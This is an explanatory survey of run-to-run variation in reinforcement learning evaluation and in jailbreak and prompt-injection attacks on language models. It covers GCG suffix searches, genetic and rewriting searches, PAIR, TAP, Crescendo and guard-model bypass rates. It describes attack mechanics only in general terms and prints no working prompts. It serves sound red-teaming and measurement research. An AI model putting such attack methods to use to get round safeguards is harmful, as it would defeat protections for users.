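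The other summaries can be computed from the curve. It crosses 50% at the median, and if no score is negative, the area under it is the mean. If one algorithm's curve is above another's at every threshold, its mean, median and IQM are at least as high. Agarwal and colleagues found that this rarely happens on large benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. Which one is better depends on whether a user cares more about getting very high scores or avoiding poor ones.

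The bootstrap also gives a 95% confidence band around a profile. The 95% applies to each threshold separately, so the chance that the true curve falls outside the band at some threshold is more than 5%.

The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{Optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n}).$$

In the example, the shortfalls are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Their average, the optimality gap, is 0.525, and lower is better. The run that scored 4.0 counts the same as one that just reached human level, so a very high score on one game can't make up for failure on another. Unlike the IQM, the optimality gap includes the worst runs in full.

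On the full Atari benchmark, the two measures ranked algorithms differently. Recent algorithms had higher typical scores than older ones but seemed to do worse on games they played below human level. The result depends on the chosen target, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets when there is no natural one. If no run can score above 1, the gap for a target of 1 is 1 minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

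### The probability of improvement

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm X scores higher than a random run of algorithm Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. For task $m$, with $N$ runs of X and $K$ runs of Y, a researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y:

$$P(X_m > Y_m) = \frac{W_m + \tfrac{1}{2}T_m}{NK}.$$

Here $W_m$ is the number of comparisons in which X's run scored higher, and $T_m$ is the number of ties, each of which counts as half a win.

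Let X be the algorithm in the example, and suppose Y scores 0.3 in all four runs on task A and 0.55 in all four on task B. On task A, one of X's runs wins, one ties and two lose, which gives 0.375. On task B, three of X's four runs win, which gives 0.75. The average is about 0.56, so a random run of X is only slightly more likely than not to beat Y, even though X's mean is twice as high.

A value of 0.5 means that neither algorithm tends to win, so the evidence favors X only if the whole bootstrap interval is above 0.5. Several claimed improvements on the Procgen games scored only 50% to 70% on this measure. The measure does not reflect the size of a gain, so an algorithm that wins every comparison by 1% gets a 1, as does one that wins every comparison by 100%.

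### Choosing the number of seeds

All of these tools describe runs that a group has already done, whereas power analysis estimates beforehand how many runs it will need. A test can report a difference that doesn't exist, with probability $\alpha$, or miss one that does, with probability $\beta$. Researchers usually set $\alpha$ to 5%. Power is $1-\beta$, the chance of detecting a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference, the spread between runs and the number of runs.

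Colas and colleagues work through an example with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. A pilot study with five seeds each gave averages of 3523 and 4905 and standard deviations of 1341 and 990. Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, gave p = 0.1, so the difference of 1382 was not significant. To find out how often five seeds would miss a true difference of that size, the first step is to divide it by its standard error:

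$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}} = \frac{1382}{\sqrt{(1341^2+990^2)/5}} \approx 1.85.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference to detect, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations and $N$ is the number of seeds per algorithm. The miss rate is then

$$\beta = F(t_\alpha - t_\varepsilon),$$

where $t_\alpha$ is the value the test requires for significance and $F$ gives the probability that a t statistic falls below a given value when there is no true difference. With five seeds $t_\alpha$ is about 1.88, so $\beta$ is $F(0.03)$, or 0.51. The experiment would miss the difference about half the time. With ten seeds, $t_\varepsilon$ rises to 2.62, $t_\alpha$ falls to 1.74 and $\beta$ is 0.19, just under the usual limit of 20%. Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds and got p = 0.0037.

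The calculation assumes a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for the second version. A two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, would still miss this difference about 31% of the time with ten seeds.

A small pilot study can make the estimated number of seeds much too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the experiment needs 17 seeds, but a five-seed pilot that underestimates the spread by 40% would give 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the final experiment than the formula gives. The pilot may also overstate the size of the difference by chance, and an experiment designed to detect that difference will then have too few seeds. It is safer to use the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

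When a paper makes several comparisons, Colas and colleagues recommend dividing $\alpha$ by the number of comparisons. With ten, each would need p < 0.005. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to avoid significance tests because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how large an effect is, and readers often take a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect.

### Normalization and tuning

To combine scores from different tasks, researchers have to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the ranking. Jordan and colleagues ranked the same eight algorithms under two systems. The first divided each score by another algorithm's average, and the second used the share of another algorithm's runs that the score beat. One algorithm was first under the first system and fifth under the second, while another went from last to second. On the Procgen benchmark, researchers often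 divide scores by those of the algorithm PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produces a few very large values that dominate the mean, and they recommend scaling by the lowest and highest possible scores instead. More runs reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of the scale, which researchers choose.

More runs don't correct for unequal tuning either. Patterson and colleagues reran a well-known HalfCheetah comparison in which soft actor-critic (SAC) had beaten DDPG with five runs each. With 30 runs and the published settings, SAC scored lower than the original paper had reported. It matched the published average only after they added a phase of 10,000 random actions that appeared in some of the original code but not in the paper. When they also gave DDPG settings tuned for this task, it did much better than the original paper had reported. When neither algorithm used the random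 phase, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC and probably better. If they had kept the weaker settings for DDPG, 30 runs would have given narrow intervals around an unfair comparison.

Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. For example, if a new method has two adjustable values and the baseline has one, researchers who test six combinations for the new method should test six values for the baseline. They also warn against reporting the scores that were used to choose the settings, which accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead over DER. The usual solution is to choose the settings with one group of seeds and report results from another. This still leaves out the uncertainty about whether the chosen settings were the best. To include it, they suggest resampling the runs for every setting, picking the best average each time, and reporting how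 much the winning score varies.

Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because researchers know their own method better than anyone else's. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing the new method on tasks where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since they probably tuned the baseline well there.

### Changes in practice since 2021

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, checked whether reporting had improved in research on multiple agents that learn to cooperate. They compared 29 papers from leading conferences between April and December 2022 with papers from 2016 to 2021. Among the recent papers, 31% reported any measure of spread, compared with 33.8% before, and a fifth gave no aggregate score. With only 29 papers, the 95% interval for the 31% figure is about 17% to 49%, so a moderate change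 in either direction is possible. The papers also appeared soon after the 2021 recommendations, so researchers had little time to change their habits.

Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had adopted the more rigorous methods, but they didn't measure adoption directly. Their survey of 144 papers from a 2022 conference counted types of experiment and found that 91% compared the performance of algorithms.

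Some recent papers use some or all of these tools. *Temporal-Causal Inference* compares its algorithms over 50 shared seeds, using paired differences and 50,000 bootstrap resamples. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first reported results from three seeds, then added a comparison over nine, using the IQM and bootstrap intervals as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. However, it computes them separately for each environment. Agarwal and colleagues found that averages on a single task need 20 to 30 runs, so intervals from nine are probably too narrow. The IQM also leaves out the two worst of the nine runs in each environment.

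Since 2021, some researchers have recommended more runs than the three to ten that Agarwal and colleagues had in mind. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases and warn that even 30 can be too few when scores are heavily skewed.

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times as much computation as influential papers have used, and that finding the best of several similar algorithms can take 1,000 seeds or more. They recommend weaker claims about rankings and more experiments on why an algorithm works, which can often use small tasks that take little computation to repeat. Agarwal and colleagues add that incentives are also an obstacle, because careful statistics usually lead to more modest claims. They suggest that conferences require better reporting,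 and note that NeurIPS already asked authors in its 2021 checklist whether they had included error bars.

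## Do gradient-based attacks give different results from run to run?

Gradient-based attacks can give different results from run to run, and the differences can be very large when an attack uses one input for many behaviors. There is little direct evidence, because Monteuuis and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work in the main 2026 study of randomness in attacks. Most of the data come from researchers who repeated GCG, the standard gradient-based attack, three to five times while studying something else.

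### Why two searches can end in different places

GCG adds a short string of text, called a suffix or trigger, to a harmful request. It then changes the suffix step by step to minimize a loss, a number that falls as a compliant opening to the model's response becomes more probable.

Training a neural network changes its weights by tiny amounts at each step, and derivatives predict the effect of such small changes well. A suffix consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A token can only be swapped whole for another, so derivatives give only a rough estimate of a swap's effect. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist promising swaps, draws a random sample from the shortlist, computes the actual loss for each sampled swap and keeps the best one.

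Two runs with different seeds sample different swaps. Once they have kept different swaps, their derivatives differ, and so do the shortlists they sample from. The runs then diverge, much as two reinforcement learning agents do after they take different actions.

GCG also keeps only one suffix at each step, so an early choice constrains every later one. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% by keeping several suffixes and not relying on the loss alone to choose among them. The experiment didn't measure variation between seeds, but it suggests that the search path strongly affects whether an attack succeeds and that a low loss doesn't reliably indicate a suffix that works.

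The starting text may also affect the results. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. GCG's success rate was 6% (3 of 50) with its usual starting text and 16% (8 of 50) with another, a gap that chance could produce. Random starting text also gave 6%. Most researchers start every GCG run from the same placeholder text, so the starting text usually adds nothing to the variation between seeds, but the choice of text could raise or lower the result of every run.

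### One suffix for many behaviors

Researchers use GCG to search for either a separate suffix for each behavior or a single suffix that works on many behaviors. The clearest evidence that results vary between runs concerns the single suffix.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether a suffix found on one model also works on others. They ran GCG three times on each of 21 models or groups of models, for 63 suffixes in total. Each search used the same 25 behaviors and could take up to 24 hours. The models responded with greedy decoding, so sampling added no variation to the responses, and a classifier judged the results.

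One of the groups consisted of two sizes of Llama 2 chat, an open model from Meta with extensive safety training. Two of the three suffixes for this group drew no harmful answers from either model. When Meade and colleagues attacked the larger model alone, two of the three suffixes again failed on every behavior. The average gain in ASR over the three was 4 percentage points, so the third suffix must have worked on about 3 of the 25 behaviors.

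Two failures in three runs give only a rough estimate of how often GCG fails, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. Meade and colleagues note that some searches hadn't converged after 24 hours, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time. They advise researchers to report an attack's effectiveness over an explicit number of runs and on many models.

They also tried to reproduce results from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. They again made three suffixes per model, but this time they used a more lenient test, counting any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success. The other model in the comparison, Vicuna, is open and did not receive the kind of safety training that Llama 2 chat did.

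| Model | Original paper | Best of three | Mean of three | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 13.3 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |

The best Llama 2 suffix came close to the original result. Judging from the mean and standard deviation, the other two each worked on only about a third of the behaviors. A group that ran the attack once could have reported a success rate as low as about 31% or as high as about 85%. Meade and colleagues attribute the gap from the original results to the random choice of 25 behaviors. That doesn't explain why their own three suffixes differed, because they appear to have optimized all three on the same behaviors.

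Variation this large is possible because all the behaviors share the luck of one search. Suppose each of $n$ behaviors has the same chance $p$ of breaking in a random run, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes for any two behaviors. The standard deviation of the ASR from run to run is then

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

If every behavior has its own search and its own luck, $\rho$ is 0. With 25 behaviors and an average ASR of 50%, the standard deviation is then 10 points. The 30 points that Meade and colleagues saw on Llama 2 correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.33. The next table shows what would happen on larger benchmarks if $\rho$ stayed the same:

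| Behaviors | SD with separate searches | SD with one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 29 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 29 points |

The value of 0.33 comes from three suffixes, so it is very rough. But for any $\rho$ well above zero, adding behaviors soon stops helping, and the only way to learn how much the attack varies is to run more searches.

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this variation. Yang and colleagues tested one shared suffix on a model that had not been used in the search. It succeeded on 63.9% of about 200 prompts, with a 95% interval of 57.2% to 70.2%, but a second search might produce a suffix whose success rate is far outside that range.

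In another experiment, Yang and colleagues made shared suffixes of three lengths, which succeeded on 75.3%, 64.1% and 45.5% of test prompts, from shortest to longest. They suggest that longer suffixes may overfit the training prompts. That may be right, but they report only one result per length, and Meade and colleagues saw larger differences between suffixes of the same length.

*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) adds momentum to GCG, so that each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. The researchers ran each version of the attack five times and scored each run by the highest ASR that any of its suffixes reached on the test behaviors. On Vicuna, the standard deviation of this score was 15.4 points for ordinary GCG and 9.0 for the best version with momentum. The best version averaged 86.1%, which was 13.4 points higher than ordinary GCG.

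If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about −6 to 33 points, so five runs were too few to establish that momentum improved the average. Showing that it made the attack more consistent would take even more runs. The runs were also parts of a five-fold experiment, which normally uses a different portion of the data each time, so the choice of behaviors probably contributed to the spread. Because the researchers picked each run's best suffix by its test score, the averages are too high, for the same reason that CURL's published Atari score was.

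### How much a suffix's success depends on luck

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 300 times on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, targeting a different behavior each time. They collected 1,200 suffixes from these runs, including some from intermediate steps, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

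The range shows how misleading one suffix can be as a measure of GCG. It's unclear how much of the difference was luck, because each search also had its own target behavior, and some targets may lead to suffixes that work more widely.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Ben-Tov and colleagues did use several seeds. They made a suffix for each of ten behaviors under each of three seeds, for 30 suffixes in total. On average, a suffix worked on 11.2% (± 2.1 points) of requests to Gemma 2. The 2.1 appears to be a standard error, as similar figures elsewhere in the paper are. If it covers all 30 suffixes, the standard deviation between single suffixes was about 11.5 points, as large as the average. The standard deviation of an average over ten suffixes would be less than 4 points.

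They also compared these suffixes with one that GCG optimized on all ten behaviors together. On Llama 3.1, at least one of the ten single-behavior suffixes beat the shared suffix under two of the seeds, but none did under the third. Researchers who used only one seed could have concluded that either approach finds the better suffix.

### A separate search for each behavior

When each behavior has its own search, the standard deviation formula with $\rho = 0$ gives an upper limit, because behaviors usually differ in difficulty. For example, if the attack always succeeds on half of the behaviors and never succeeds on the rest, the ASR is 50% in every run.

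For 100 behaviors, the limit is 5 points, much less than the 30 points for a shared suffix. The difference between two runs can still have a standard deviation of up to 7 points, so two runs of the same attack could differ by up to 14 points without anything unusual having happened. Many papers would present a difference that large between two attacks as a clear improvement.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran GCG separately on each example in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study of models of very different sizes. Most of their experiments attacked classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email, and an attack succeeded if it made the classifier give the wrong category. For these experiments they used at least three seeds and reported the median, lowest and highest results. This is more informative than a single number, but it may not isolate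 the effect of randomness in the attack, because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves and differences between seeds may also come from training.

Howe and colleagues reported 95% Wilson intervals for their one jailbreak task, but no range over seeds. These intervals are more informative than an interval for a shared suffix, because they ran a separate search for each request.

*Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) also used a separate search for each request. It compared GCG with a modified version on eight models and repeated the experiment three times. The modification raised the success rate by more than 30 points on two Llama 2 chat models. Luck in separate searches could hardly produce so large a gain unless there were very few requests, so three repetitions are enough to show that the modification helped, though they would not be enough for a gain of 3 or 4 points on a typical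 benchmark.

### Success rates near 0% or 100%

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) give the most direct evidence that a gradient-based method can give stable results, in *SALSA*. They trained a small neural network on suffixes that GCG had found, then drew new suffixes from it. They counted a behavior as broken if at least one of 100 suffixes worked. Over five seeds, the average ASR on a Llama 2 chat model was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

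However, Rajput and Subramanyam used the same generator for all five seeds and changed only which suffixes they drew from it. They didn't repeat the GCG searches or the training, which may cause more of the random variation. Drawing 100 suffixes for each behavior also hides most of the variation between individual suffixes. With one suffix per behavior, the ASR was 5%.

The success rate was also so high that it had little room to vary. With 100 behaviors and an average of 98.6%, the formula for separate searches gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, close to the observed 1.1. With an average of 50%, the same formula gives 5 points. The small standard deviation therefore shows that the attack nearly always succeeds on this model, but it is weak evidence of how much the success rate would vary on a harder one.

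Even so, the paper's main result for this model, which came from a separate run, was 96%, lower than any of the five seeds. Given the reported mean and standard deviation, all five must have scored above 96%.

The attack reached 100% on two other models, which Rajput and Subramanyam point out makes it impossible to observe differences between seeds. It had the most room to vary on GPT-4o, where its ASR was 45%, but they ran it only once on that model because each additional seed would have meant paying for 10,000 more responses. They compared the 45% with 32% for suffixes taken directly from the generator's training data and concluded that the generator improves on that data. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, and it doesn't account for the possibility that a second generator would do better or worse.

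The same problem occurs when success rates are near zero. In Meade and colleagues' study, the three suffixes for the larger Llama 2 chat model scored about 0%, 0% and 12%. The standard deviation was only 7 points, compared with 30 on the smaller model, even though two of the three runs failed completely. When success rates are this low, the share of runs that have any success is more informative than the standard deviation.

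High success rates can hide differences between attacks as well as between runs. The modification in *Mind the Inconspicuous* gained more than 30 points on Llama 2 but only 1.8 on Vicuna, where ordinary GCG already succeeded most of the time. Howe and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting the attack's strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

### Why published GCG results disagree

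*Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates for GCG on the same Llama 2 model and collection of harmful requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The paper attributes the differences mainly to randomness in the attack.

Luck could plausibly explain the gap if the attack used one suffix for all behaviors. Meade and colleagues tried to reproduce the 88% result, and the results from their own three suffixes covered most of the range between the highest and lowest figures. If the attack ran a separate search for each of 100 or more behaviors, luck can't explain a gap of 64 points, because the standard deviation would be at most 5 points. Most of the gap would then have to come from differences in the attack setup, such as the chat template, numerical precision or token filtering, or in how the researchers judged the responses.

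*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives a limit of 1 to 3 percentage points for JailbreakBench, but this covers only new tests of existing jailbreak inputs. It does not cover a second run of GCG, which would repeat the search for inputs.

The uncertainty matters most when GCG serves as the baseline for a new attack. *Sockpuppetting* reports that GCG did about as well as a method without any search on two newer models. The paper acknowledges that its version of GCG stops early when it no longer finds improvements, which may have weakened it slightly. It advises readers to treat the reported gaps as relative to this baseline, because a stronger run or version of GCG could make them smaller.

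## Do search-based attacks give different results from run to run?

Search-based attacks do give different results from run to run. The set of behaviors they break usually changes much more than the number. When an attack runs a separate search for each of 100 behaviors, chance typically moves the ASR by about 3 percentage points. With only ten behaviors, or one search for a whole benchmark, it can move the ASR by 20 points or more. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies.

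### Which behaviors an attack breaks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted to know whether different safeguards around a model, such as input filters and guard models, fail on the same behaviors. Two safeguards can appear to share a weakness only because some behaviors are easy to break every time, so the researchers first measured how closely repeated attacks agree without any safeguards. The correlation of 0.62 between those attacks served as their baseline.

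The experiment used a genetic search to attack Vicuna on the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench. The search keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores each by how probable it makes a compliant opening to the response, and recombines and mutates the best ones. Each behavior had its own search and seed. A language model judged each final response five times, and the majority verdict counted.

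The attack succeeded on about 74% of behaviors. The 0.62 is the average for the three pairs of runs, which gave 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56. If both runs have success rate $p$ and the correlation between them is $\phi$, the share of behaviors that break in both is

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.74$ and $\phi = 0.62$, this is 0.548 + 0.119, or about 67%. For 100 behaviors, the expected result is:

| | Second run succeeds | Second run fails |
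|---|---|---|
| First run succeeds | 67 | 7 |
| First run fails | 7 | 19 |

Both runs have an attack success rate (ASR) of 74%, but about 15 of the 100 behaviors change outcome between them. If the outcomes of the two runs were independent, we would expect 38 to change.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) has actual counts of this kind from a different task, in which AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agents reproduced 56 flaws in one run and 52 in the next. The outcome changed for 18 flaws, with 11 reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second. The correlation between the two runs' outcomes was 0.64.

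### How far the total moves

The correlation also makes it possible to estimate how much the ASR varies between runs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that behavior $i$ breaks in a random run. If every behavior had the same chance, two runs would agree only by coincidence and $\phi$ would be 0. If every $p_i$ were either 0 or 1, the runs would agree completely. In general, $\phi$ is the variance of the $p_i$ divided by $p(1-p)$. With separate searches on the same $n$ behaviors, the standard deviation of the ASR between runs is

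$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\phi)}{n}}.$$

For the genetic search, this comes to 2.7 points on 100 behaviors. Ignoring the differences in difficulty between behaviors would give 4.4 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed also fitted a statistical model to their results with and without safeguards, and differences between behaviors accounted for 69% of the variance in outcomes.

A standard deviation of 2.7 points can reverse small differences between attacks, but rarely large ones. Suppose two attacks both vary this much, and a researcher runs each once on the same 100 behaviors. An attack that is truly 2 points better on those behaviors will score lower about 30% of the time. If it is 5 points better, this happens about 10% of the time, and if it is 10 points better, less than 1% of the time.

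### How much comes from the search

The judge causes few of the differences between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed regraded identical responses, they got a correlation of 0.93. At a success rate of 74%, that corresponds to about 3 changed outcomes per 100 behaviors, compared with 15 when the search was rerun.

One of the two researchers also labeled 618 responses by hand, including every one on which the judge's five votes split. Replacing the judge's labels with these lowered the correlation between runs only from 0.62 to 0.59, so the judge's mistakes don't explain much of the disagreement either.

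A smaller part of the variation comes from the target model. When they reran 700 of the final prompts with greedy decoding, 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals, typically after matching for about 450 characters. Computers process prompts in batches, and a different batch changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

Commercial models can vary much more. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

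### A harder target and a second attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic search three times on Llama 2 chat, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. On Vicuna, they tried a second search, in which an attacking language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This search tested about a thirtieth as many candidates per behavior as the genetic search. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the reported success rates and correlations, assuming 100 behaviors.

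| Search and target | ASR | Average correlation | Broken in both runs | Changed outcome | SD of the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, Vicuna | 74% | 0.62 | 67 | 15 | 2.7 points |
| Genetic search, Llama 2 | 15% | 0.30 | 6 | 17 | 3.0 points |
| Rewriting search, Vicuna | 22% | 0.30 | 10 | 24 | 3.5 points |

On Llama 2, a behavior that breaks in one run has only about a 40% chance of breaking in the next, compared with 90% on Vicuna under the same attack. A list of the behaviors that one run broke on Llama 2 is therefore a poor guide to which ones are vulnerable, even though the attack success rate is about as stable as on Vicuna.

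The rewriting search may be inherently less consistent than the genetic search, or its budget may have been too small, and the experiment can't show which. The correlations are also imprecise. On Llama 2, the three pairs of runs gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. They vary this much because each run had only about 15 successes, so a few behaviors can change the result a great deal.

Because of these repeat runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed could not attribute the correlations between safeguards to shared weaknesses. On Vicuna, those correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across pairs of safeguards, leaving out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, almost as high as the most correlated pair.

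On Llama 2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline. A third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that one pair of runs is not enough to estimate how consistent an attack is.

The researchers also corrected a mistake in an earlier version of the study, which had used the same stream of random numbers for searches against different safeguards. If neither safeguard affected the search, both searches followed the same path and succeeded on the same behaviors, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were. Sharing seeds can help in reinforcement learning when the aim is to compare two averages, but here it distorted the agreement the researchers wanted to measure.

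The genetic search got past the guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or safe, on 3% of attempts. The rewriting search got past it on 19%, despite having a much smaller budget, and its three runs gave 22%, 17% and 19%. Changing the type of attack therefore made a larger difference than changing the seed, and repeating the genetic search would not have exposed the guard model's weakness to the rewriting search.

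Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a gradient-based attack, but they report no comparison between repeated runs, so it provides no evidence about the effect of seeds. Their tests with a fixed, gradient-generated suffix show how much the type of attack matters. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with the suffix but none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search.

### Five seeds on ten prompts

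Monteuuis and colleagues tested more attacks on more models, using five seeds for each. Their four attacks were:

- Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request
- PAIR, in which a second language model revises the request after each failure
- TAP, which works like PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once
- Crescendo, which leads up to the request over a conversation

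The targets were five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a classifier built on a language model.

In most combinations of attack, model and judge, the highest and lowest ASRs of the five runs were at most 20 points apart. The exception was Best-of-N with the larger judge, where the gap reached 50 points under a strict rule that required ten harmful verdicts. PAIR ranked first, TAP second and Best-of-N third with every seed. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that papers need not report the seed when they only rank attacks, but they advise averaging over at least three seeds when reporting the ASR.

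How strongly the results support this conclusion depends on the number of prompts, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text attributes the 50-point gap partly to the use of only ten prompts, where one changed outcome shifts the result by 10 points. The appendix computes confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 outcomes. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviors, so the larger number can't be right if each prompt is a separate behavior. Nearly all the percentages in the results are even, which is consistent with ten prompts and five seeds, because each of the 50 outcomes would then count for 2 points.

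For an attack success rate of 80%, 5,000 outcomes give a 95% interval of about 79% to 81%, while 50 outcomes give 67% to 89%. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the 50 outcomes come from five runs on the same ten prompts, which carry less information than runs on 50 different prompts.

Using a small set of prompts can also account for most of the variation between seeds. If the attacks were as consistent as the genetic search on Vicuna, the standard deviation on ten behaviors would be 8.5 points, and the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by 20 points on average. On 100 behaviors, the average gap would be 6 points, so the 20-point gaps don't mean that luck would matter as much on a full benchmark. The 50-point gap is harder to explain this way, because even if the runs' results on each behavior were unrelated, the average gap on ten behaviors would be at most about 37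 points.

The stable order is better evidence, because if the three attacks were equally good, the chance of getting the same order in all five runs would be less than one in 1,000. The differences between them are probably real for these ten prompts. But all five runs used the same prompts, so the order could change on another ten, and attacks with closer success rates could swap places with a new seed. The order may also depend on how researchers score the attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a change in the evaluation procedure moved one attack family from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

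### Requiring ten harmful verdicts

Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rates it harmful several times in a row. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

The effect depends entirely on the judge's temperature. At zero, the judge always repeated its first verdict, so requiring ten made no difference. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for Crescendo, which went from 86% to 32% when it needed ten harmful verdicts. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an increase in the ASR from a single verdict, but the detailed results report a decrease.)

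If the judge labels a response harmful with probability $q$ each time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is $q^{10}$. That is 90% for $q = 0.99$, 60% for $q = 0.95$ and 35% for $q = 0.9$. The stricter rule will therefore reject a harmful answer about four times in ten, even if the judge labels it correctly 95% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the 12 to 24 points as the amount by which a single verdict overstates success, but that holds only if a response with mixed verdicts should count as a failure. A single fresh verdict gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would call responses harmful, while the ten-verdict rule measures how often it would do so all ten times. A majority vote reduces the judge's randomness without failing every response that gets mixed verdicts. With five votes and $q = 0.95$, it would accept the response more than 99% of the time.

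A single verdict overstates success when it is the one that ended the search. An attack that stops at the first harmful verdict may have found a harmless response that the judge mislabeled, and this becomes more likely as the attack tries more candidates. Consistent with this, Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one to accept a prompt during the search raised the later ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points.

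Their ten-verdict test gives little evidence about whether a jailbreak would work again. With the judge's temperature at zero, the ASR did not fall as the number of verdicts rose, even though the target model was sampling its responses. The judge was therefore probably grading the same response each time. To test whether the jailbreak works repeatedly, they would need to get a new response from the target model before each verdict.

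### When one search decides the whole result

As with a shared GCG suffix, the result of a search-based attack can also depend on a single search. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) attacked language models acting as judges, for instance grading answers to math problems. Each search looked for a single text that would fool the judge on every item. They ran 18 searches for each setup, using three attacking models with six seeds each, and tested the best text from each search on 60 new items.

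With GPT-5.4 grading math answers from a simple prompt, the average ASR was 28% and the standard deviation between searches was 36 points. If luck had affected each item independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 6 points. Some searches found a text that worked very well and others found nothing. An unknown part of the spread comes from differences between the three attacking models, so the seed alone would produce a standard deviation below 36 points.

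In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Go-Explore, a search method from reinforcement learning, to look for prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They compared two ways of deciding whether a situation was new. Over five seeds, one version triggered the security detector an average of 1.8 times per run (standard deviation 1.3) and the other 4.6 times (standard deviation 6.0). The difference is only about one standard error, and neither version was consistently ahead.

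One seed produced 16 of the second version's 23 detections. Bhatt and colleagues used only that seed to test whether extra rewards would help the search. With the rewards, detections fell from 16 to 1, and they concluded that the rewards were harmful. But the other four seeds had averaged fewer than two detections without the extra rewards, so the drop may mostly reflect an unusually lucky baseline. Small differences in these counts are even less informative because between 70% and 90% of all detections in the study were false alarms.

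### How the variation compares with reinforcement learning

Bhatt and colleagues' single searches resemble reinforcement learning runs, because an early lucky find changes what the program tries next and no other searches average out the effect. The result of one search on one behavior is just as uncertain, particularly against a model that usually refuses.

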